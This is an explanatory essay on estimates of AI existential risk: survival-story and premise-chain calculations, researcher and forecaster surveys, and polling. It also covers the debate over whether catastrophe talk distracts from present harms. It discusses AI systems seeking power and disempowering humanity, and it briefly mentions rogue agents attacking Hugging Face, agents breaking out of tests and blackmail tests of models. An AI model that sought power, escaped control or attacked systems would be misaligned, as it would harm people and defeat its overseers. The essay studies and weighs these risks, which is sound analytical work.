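- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. "Destroyed" here means extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a future in which AI governs but leaves people free to run their own lives, though many would call that disempowerment.

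Each possibility has its difficulties. A technical plateau would have to persist despite all the money and talent now going into AI. It would also have to come early, because even human-level systems could be dangerous if millions of them controlled much of the economy and weaponry. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but every country and company would gain by breaking it.

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible ways to get a ban on AI research, as when the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. Preventing an accident could therefore also prevent a ban. They imagine a safety tool that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Without a disaster, nobody bans the research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. They don't want anyone to cause accidents, but they do want people to be ready to push for a ban after one. Accidents don't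 always lead to bans, however, and cars remain legal even though they kill over a million people a year.

Alignment requires less than moral perfection, since a system that was indifferent to people might leave them alone. But it would still compete with them for energy and materials. It would also be useless to the companies that built it, so if it left Earth without harming anyone, they would go back to building one they could exploit.

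Even with oversight, small risks add up over time. If the chance of disaster were only 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. This result depends heavily on the period considered and assumes that the yearly risk never falls. The same reasoning would make nuclear war look nearly inevitable.

Each percentage in the table assumes that the possibilities above it have failed, so multiplying the chances that each possibility fails gives the chance of destruction.

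| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Trusts alignment most | Trusts a ban most | Pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

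The strong optimist's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine for each possibility, which compounds to a factor of 6,561 for the overall risk. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% would still need to be 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work to bring the risk down to 5%. That is a lot of confidence, though not an absurd amount, to place in methods that nobody has tried on a superintelligence.

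The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list might be incomplete, in which case the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. For example, well-aligned systems might keep misaligned ones in check. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth way to survive but doubted that their method overestimates the risk by much. Rival systems might fight instead of bargaining, or the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe had reduced their abilities.

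### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith estimates the chance of catastrophe by 2070. He gives each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building powerful AI systems that plan and understand power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
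| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith sees a big step between the fourth premise and the fifth because a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The last premise is not quite certain because AI systems that took over might conceivably create a good future. He thinks people should not lose power by accident, but he doesn't hold that they must keep it forever.

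Modest changes to the probabilities of the premises change Carlsmith's estimate a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Someone who thinks that progress since 2021 has settled the first two premises can set both to 100%, which gives 9.9%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

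### What researchers and forecasters estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers on this question. In autumn 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues responded. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.

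Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means, but the change of wording doubled the median. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves.

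From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament comparing the forecasts of experts with those of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, which experts put at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Structured debate hardly brought the two groups closer.

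A later check on AI progress found that the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to developments that then happened, while the superforecasters had given them 9.7%. This is a reason to give superforecasters' views on AI less weight. But the check covered only developments that happened, so it can't show how often the experts expected things that didn't. Predicting AI progress is also different from predicting extinction.

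Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked a new panel of experts about AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but this time with AI as the direct cause. The experts answered for a future in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

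| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Superforecasters gave smaller disasters higher odds than experts did. They put the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%. Experts put it at 62%, and the general public at 35%.

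None of these figures is directly comparable with Carlsmith's. The panel's question would cover a plague that someone made with AI's help, but not a takeover in which nobody died.

Well-known individuals disagree even more. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and around 20% from Elon Musk. LeCun says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk at more than 10% in September 2026. Hinton estimates 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

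### What the numbers are worth

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so their starting estimate depends on which comparison they choose. It is low if they compare superintelligence with past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and higher if they compare it with humans, who came to dominate less intelligent species. But Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice.

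People also mean different things by "catastrophe". Scribner cites a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even if progress was rapid. Much of the gap probably comes from what each survey counted as a catastrophe, though the two groups of experts may also differ.

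Without data, people tend to start from a number they have heard and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Estimates of 5%, 10% and 20% now circulate widely, so each new one is less independent than it looks. Carlsmith admits that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

Estimates of the risk also depend on who gives them. Carlsmith notes that he and the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it. Researchers who rarely think about it may not know the arguments. Only 21% of the 111 AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn them.

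Long chains of premises tend to lower an estimate, partly because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to only 35%. Yudkowsky calls a version of this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". People may also fail to imagine how the world would look if the earlier premises had come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the next step would seem much less far-fetched than it does today. A catastrophe could also happen by a route that the premises leave out, so Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower limit.

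Using few premises can also mislead, because a vivid story makes it easy to overlook how many things would all have to happen. Carlsmith tried a three-premise version and again got about 5%, though he admits he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Leaving a way to survive out of a list of survival stories has the opposite effect, making the risk look higher. Dung therefore suggests combining the two methods, with survival stories giving an upper limit on the risk and chains of dangers a lower one. This narrows the range only for people who agree on the input probabilities. The limits would also have to cover the same period, but Carlsmith's calculation stops in 2070 and the survival stories run for thousands of years.

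## The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics care more about how much people talk about an AI catastrophe than about how likely it is. They argue that such talk draws attention away from immediate harms.

Talk of catastrophe can distract from present harms even if the danger is real. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a parliament delays a bill against deepfake fraud to hold hearings on extinction. People will lose money that the bill would have saved them, whatever AI does later. But if the parliament ignores the warnings and passes the bill on time, the warnings have not distracted it, even if the danger is imaginary.

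Commentators hold every combination of views on whether AI catastrophe is a real risk and whether talking about it distracts from present harms. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls extinction a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Branko Marcetic also thinks the debate makes people forget present harm, but writes in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that they should still worry about superintelligence. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, take the danger of extinction seriously and see no reason to stop talking about present harms. Narayanan considers the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, but has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument.

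The word "distract" also implies that attention should have stayed where it was. Whether it should have depends on how big the danger is, because moving attention to a serious threat may be right.

### Four claims in one

People who say that catastrophe is a distraction may mean any of four things:

1. **Public concern.** People who hear about catastrophe worry less about immediate harms.
2. **Lawmaking.** Governments and legislatures spend time and powers on catastrophe that they would otherwise have spent on immediate harms.
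3. **Money and research.** Funders and researchers turn to catastrophe and away from immediate harms.
4. **Who is listened to.** Journalists and officials consult people who warn of catastrophe instead of people who study immediate harms or suffer from them.

Evidence about one of these claims may have little bearing on the others. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that warnings of existential risk did not make people less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats this as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how such warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

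Marcetic argues that talk of catastrophe draws public concern away from present harms. His main example comes from a CNN report about an analyst at a US special operations command who used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot made up the detail that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off to help intercept it before officials noticed the mistake. Marcetic argues that AI is dangerous now because it makes errors and people trust it anyway.

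The example also shows that a danger can be both immediate and existential, since a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the Noema essay by Blake Richards and three co-authors, argues that an accident with nuclear weapons is more likely to involve a flawed AI system than a superintelligent one. Someone who worries only about superintelligence, or only about bias and privacy, could miss such dangers.

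The claim about lawmaking became prominent in June 2023, when *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to Swoboda and colleagues, it argued that such talk encourages nations to race for better AI and weakens calls for regulation. An essay in *Scientific American* similarly accused AI companies of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Thorstad added in a 2024 blog post, summarised by Swoboda and colleagues, that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as careful and gives politicians an excuse for not dealing with the problems AI causes now.

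Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, has made a similar charge since at least 2023. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that executives market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable they are. She calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

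James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, makes all four claims in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). He is most specific about money and research. He writes that donors in the effective altruism movement paid for work on AI safety, and that universities short of funds set up centres to study existential risk. Young researchers then chose subjects that offered money and prestige. He adds that the people who look at violent and abusive material all day to train content filters get little attention, although their work also makes AI safer.

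In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball is mainly concerned with whose views get attention. He finds it odd that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, set off a political scramble in September 2026. In his view, journalists assumed that people who build AI must understand how it will develop, so few asked how Coxon or his colleague Evan Hubinger knew what they claimed to know.

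In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) complains that reporters described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as having "gone rogue". He cites Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI's poor security, and he thinks the story of a rogue machine takes the blame off the company. His complaint about the wording is fair, but the incident is also evidence of how agents behave when safeguards fail, so reporters had good reason to cover the agents' behaviour as well as OpenAI's security.

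These critics disagree about motives. O'Sullivan says the shift of attention is deliberate, while Ball thinks many people who issue warnings are sincere. A sincere warning can distract as much as a cynical one, so the four claims do not depend on the industry's motives.

### The argument premise by premise

People who make the distraction claim seldom explain how the distraction works. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their reasoning as an argument with two premises. (One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for the 2023 pause.)

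The first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while they call for self-regulation.
- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of catastrophe causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

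They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed people. More investment could also pay for work on present problems.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives are prominent in the debate, but they point out that executives were powerful before anyone worried about superintelligence. Companies in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products. They add that many academics and others with nothing to sell signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

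Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards future harms. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. OpenAI employees complained to a US regulator that year that the company's contracts stopped them from reporting safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take the complaint as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm.

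In 2024, California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. They concede that talk of catastrophe could cause some distraction. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased and abusive material from training data, but this might help little against a superintelligence. They judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported".

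### How far the finding holds

The finding is fair as a judgment of the critics, who rarely offer evidence for the causal link they assert. It is a weaker reason to believe that no distraction takes place. ChatGPT may well have started the investment boom, but warnings could still have added to it. Seymour suggests that investors may conclude that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone is worth an enormous amount of money. Neither side has measured that effect.

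Swoboda and colleagues also argue that interest in immediate harms has held steady or grown, citing Google searches and continued funding for AI ethics organisations. But interest in nearly everything about AI grew after ChatGPT, so talk of catastrophe could have drawn attention away from present harms even if concern about them rose. For example, concern about biased software might have risen by 20% when it would have risen by 50% without that talk. Their evidence on searches and funding also dates from 2023, soon after the warnings became prominent, when many slower effects would not yet have shown.

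Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms also depends on what counts as attention. O'Sullivan cites the same executive order as Swoboda and colleagues but draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees that it mentions civil rights and labour, but says it placed its strongest obligations on companies that train very large models, which had to give the government technical information. Present harms seem to be a serious concern of the order if we count its topics, but a secondary one if we compare the force of its provisions. Counting bills or speeches can mislead in the same way.

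The reconstruction, which lists four effects, also omits changes in what the public worries about and any effect on grants or researchers' careers. A critic who claims only that talk of catastrophe diverts research money can therefore accept everything Swoboda and colleagues say about executives and politicians. Their objections undermine one argument that such talk distracts from present harms, but each of the four claims still has to be tested separately.

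### Why the two worries might help each other

Several defenders of talk about catastrophe think that worries about catastrophe and worries about present harms complement each other. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, suggest that warnings about existential risk add to the reasons for regulating AI now.

Some remedies address both present harms and catastrophic risks. If a law gives outside auditors access to an AI model, they can check whether it discriminates against job applicants and whether it deceives its users. If companies have to report serious incidents, regulators learn about chatbots that harm children as well as agents that break out of a test. Liability gives a company a reason to look for both kinds of fault before it releases a product.

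In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) reply to *Nature*'s editorial and find it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also describe ways in which the dangers are connected. Algorithms that keep people hooked on their phones may contribute to a mental health crisis, which would make society worse at dealing with every other threat. And people who follow the most advanced systems may be the first to notice a near-term danger, such as language models that help someone build a weapon.

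In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely argues that job losses and security dangers are both reasons to limit the AI industry's concentrated power, so people who fear either share a political opponent. Narayanan gives a similar reason for changing his mind. He says that since 2023 campaigners on AI ethics and on AI safety have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

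The remedies overlap less in practice than this suggests. An auditor who looks for bias compares how a system treats different groups of people, while one who looks for deception places a model in simulated situations like those in the blackmail tests. Both need access to the model, but they need different skills and may compete for the same budget. Liability works well when there are survivors who can sue and a company that can pay, but it can't compensate anyone after an extinction. It can deter extinction only indirectly, by punishing smaller failures of the same kind.

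Work on present concerns may also help with long-term dangers more than the reverse. Richards and his co-authors argue in Noema that it can reduce those dangers, and they take this as a reason to put present concerns first. Someone who fears superintelligence could answer that removing bias from a hiring tool doesn't teach anyone how to control a system smarter than people. A ban on superintelligence would likewise do nothing for a warehouse worker whose breaks are timed by existing software. So even if the two concerns are complementary, that doesn't settle how to divide attention between them.

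### When a distraction might be worth it

Price and Connelly offer another reply, that talk of catastrophe may draw attention away from present harms and that it should. They cite the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rocket's seals fail, but managers overruled them.

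Price and Connelly suggest commercial flying as a rough guide to the most risk anyone should accept from AI. They count about one serious accident for every 10 million flights. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 38,000 times as high. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a risk per flight and the other covers the rest of the century. But a critic would still have to be extremely confident that the danger is negligible to put the risk below the limit, and they doubt that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to justify such confidence.

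The rule has no clear stopping point. People also feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that smashes particles together, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Leigh Phillips mentions this and other false alarms in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), but answers that the story of the boy who cried wolf doesn't teach that wolves don't exist. Phillips concludes that each warning must be judged on its evidence. For AI, that means debating the premises about goals and power, which many people on both sides would prefer to do.

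How much attention a danger deserves also depends on what that attention can achieve, not only on the danger's size. After a thousand hours of hearings on extinction, another hour may achieve almost nothing, when it could lead to a law if spent on a neglected problem such as insurance software that wrongly denies claims. Grossman (2026) takes roughly this position in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*. He thinks existential risk deserves some attention, but that governments already have proven ways of dealing with disruptive technology and that fixating on the apocalypse helps people who don't want to use those methods.

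### Limited time, and the opposite complaint

The critics' best reply is that passing two laws at once is harder for a legislature than caring about two problems at once is for the public. A legislature has a fixed number of days, its committees have few staff who understand AI, and a party can prioritize only so many bills. Richards and his co-authors add that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a subject that catches on can dominate public debate.

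This makes distraction possible but doesn't show which topics lose attention. Hearings on superintelligence could take time from hearings on biased software, or from hearings on farming. Richards and his co-authors were mostly worried about other large dangers, such as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. If talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from those, it might be a serious distraction without reducing attention to AI's immediate harms.

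Some people who fear catastrophe make the opposite complaint, that immediate harms draw attention away from the danger of extinction. Yudkowsky has complained that smaller present-day issues derailed the effort to keep AI from killing everyone. A related worry is that officials who associate "AI safety" with partisan arguments about bias will stop listening when someone warns them about extinction. Anyone who argues that attention is scarce has to take this complaint seriously, because either topic could take attention from the other. Both complaints could be true in different places, for instance if extinction dominates discussion at an international summit and chatbots for children dominate it in a state legislature.

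### What would settle each claim

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public concern | People who read warnings of catastrophe in a randomised experiment then worry less about immediate harms than people who read something else | They worry just as much or more, and this lasts through months of such news |
| Lawmaking | Bills on immediate harms stall or get weaker once a legislature takes up catastrophe, but not in similar legislatures that ignore it | Legislatures that take up catastrophe pass such bills as readily as the others, or pass laws that serve both purposes |
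| Money and research | Funders cut grants for work on immediate harms to pay for work on catastrophe, or researchers change subject to follow the money | The money comes from donors who would not otherwise have paid for work on immediate harms, and few researchers switch |
| Who is listened to | Experts on immediate harms get fewer invitations and quotations when people who warn of catastrophe get more | They get as many as they otherwise would have, perhaps because reporters want a critic's view |

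Researchers can run a randomized experiment only on the claim about public concern, because they can't assign legislatures at random to hear about extinction. To test the other claims, they have to compare similar places or look for direct evidence of a choice, such as a funder's announcement that it is moving money between work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk.

Researchers testing this claim also have to decide whether to measure the amount of attention present harms get or their share of it. Suppose newspapers quote experts on bias in 100 of their 200 articles about AI one year, and in 150 of 600 a few years later. The experts' share has fallen from 50% to 25%, but readers come across them more often. Because newspapers can print more articles, the larger amount may matter more there. At a hearing with six seats for witnesses, the share matters, because a seat given to someone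 who warns of extinction can't go to an expert on bias.

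## What surveys and experiments show about public attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern in three randomised online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi ran all three studies in 2024: one in February with 3,000 Americans, one in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one in June with 4,800 Americans. Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a few lines of text under it. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the tone the same across groups, Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite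 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause the problem or be able to cause it. "Likelihood" meant the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The May study added likelihood and impact because Hoes and Gilardi had realised that the capability measure might mix the two.

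The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the P value, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. A low value means chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risks, capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
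| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

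Headlines warning of catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but the effect was modest, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of six of the seven immediate risks also rose, although only one of those increases has strong statistical support. If the warnings had distracted people from immediate risks, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the May study, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A critic would predict such a fall, since losing a job might seem less important to someone who has just read about extinction. The fall did not recur in the larger June study. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large drop is unlikely but a small one remains possible. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger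 than its summary of the results, which reports no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

People in the June study also rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The equal impact ratings are odd, because human extinction would be far worse than biased software or job losses. Participants may have given lower impact ratings to outcomes they thought would never happen, in which case the scale did not measure quite what Hoes and Gilardi intended.

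### What five headlines cannot settle

Participants read the headlines and gave their ratings in the same survey, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would wear off or build up over months of such news. Most participants had probably heard warnings about AI and extinction before 2024, so the studies measured the effect of five more headlines, not of the whole debate.

The headlines also didn't have to compete with each other, because each group read about only one kind of risk. A newspaper that leads with extinction may have no room on its front page for a story about biased hiring software. Readers who never see that story can lose interest in hiring bias even if the extinction story didn't change their views. A more realistic experiment would let people choose what to read from a page with both kinds of story, and question them again weeks later.

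The ratings also provide little evidence about politics. Someone can rate job losses at 8 out of 10 for likelihood both before and after reading about extinction, yet write to a legislator about only one of these risks. The sample did not include legislators. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones, and the experiments support little more than that.

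### Which messages people find compelling

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to study what would move people to act (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They tested 18 short messages on AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling.

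Among the message themes, jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children were the most consistent, all doing about equally well. Mental health did poorly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

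This method forces people to choose, so respondents can't call everything important. But the results are only relative, and one theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues measured what people said would move them, not whether they signed or wrote anything. In their focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected that worry with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

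Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who believe that the danger of extinction is real and want the public to demand regulation that would reduce it. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they think this will create more pressure for such regulation. This is nearly the reverse of the distraction claim, since in their view concern about immediate harms builds support for measures against catastrophe. This strategy also gives them a reason to welcome their result, although one might have expected people who fear extinction to hope for the opposite.

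They attribute the result to people's tendencies to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The test did not examine any of these explanations. People might simply have found the messages about extinction less believable.

Their data on internet searches also suggest that warnings of extinction had not come to dominate public attention by 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement and the call for a pause. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

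### How fear of extinction has changed

Opinion has moved since then, but it is hard to say how far. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare because most surveys are run only once. YouGov is one of the few polling firms to have repeated its questions.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberal Americans and 45% of conservative Americans were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

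The rise was uneven. Among all adults, 37% were concerned about extinction in March 2025, below the 2023 figures for both liberals and conservatives, and 45% were in April 2026. Concern was therefore growing again before the attack on Hugging Face in July and the warnings from people inside AI companies in September.

One possible reason for the split between liberals and conservatives is that they respond differently to the people giving the warnings. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told respondents that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may also have influenced conservatives, but there is little direct evidence for either explanation.

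Democrats were also more concerned about AI than Republicans on other questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

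### Why the polls give such different numbers

Several polls that autumn gave much higher figures than YouGov's. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk that it could do so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted companies to slow development rather than stop it.

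The figures differ so much partly because the questions differ. In 2023, large majorities of both parties agreed that AI "could someday" threaten the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), but fewer than half of liberals or conservatives told YouGov that year that they were concerned about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found in a survey of 3,008 registered voters that a much smaller share think extinction is *likely*.

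| What the question asked | When | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could AI someday threaten the existence of the human race? (WIOD) | August 2023 | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac University) | September 2026 | 73% |
| Are you concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race? (YouGov) | April 2026 | 45% |
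| Are you concerned that *a technology* will cause the end of the human race? (YouGov) | Early 2026 | 41% |
| Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? (Jain) | May and June 2026 | 27% of voters |

Someone can agree that AI could potentially threaten survival without worrying that it will end the human race. The answer options also affect the results. YouGov let people say they were not sure, and 18% did, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Excluding the unsure respondents raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 55%. The polls were also taken some months apart, so part of the gap may be a real change in opinion.

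The two YouGov questions in the table show why small differences between poll results should be interpreted cautiously. AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. Yet slightly fewer people expressed the broader fear, perhaps because the word "AI" brings a definite danger to mind. One commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* argues that the wording of YouGov's question about concern probably biases its results. That bias would affect the measured level of concern more than the trend, provided that the wording stays the same.

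Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. This suggests that the argument about misaligned goals describes the less common fear, even in a month when much of the news was about rogue agents. It doesn't show that most people put present harms above future ones, because humans using AI could include future harms such as an engineered plague.

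### Whether other worries fell

If fear of extinction pushes out other worries, those worries should have shrunk as the fear grew. YouGov put its question about extinction and the same list of 15 possible harms to about 1,100 American adults in March 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) and again around April 1, 2026 (*AI*, 2026).

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned, 2025 | Very concerned, 2026 | Very or somewhat, 2025 | Very or somewhat, 2026 |
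| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of the human race | 14% | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 48% | 45% | 77% | 76% |
| Erosion of privacy | 53% | 54% | 83% | 81% |
| Misleading deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 85% | 81% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 35% | 37% | 64% | 65% |
| Worse mental health problems | 33% | 43% | 65% | 72% |
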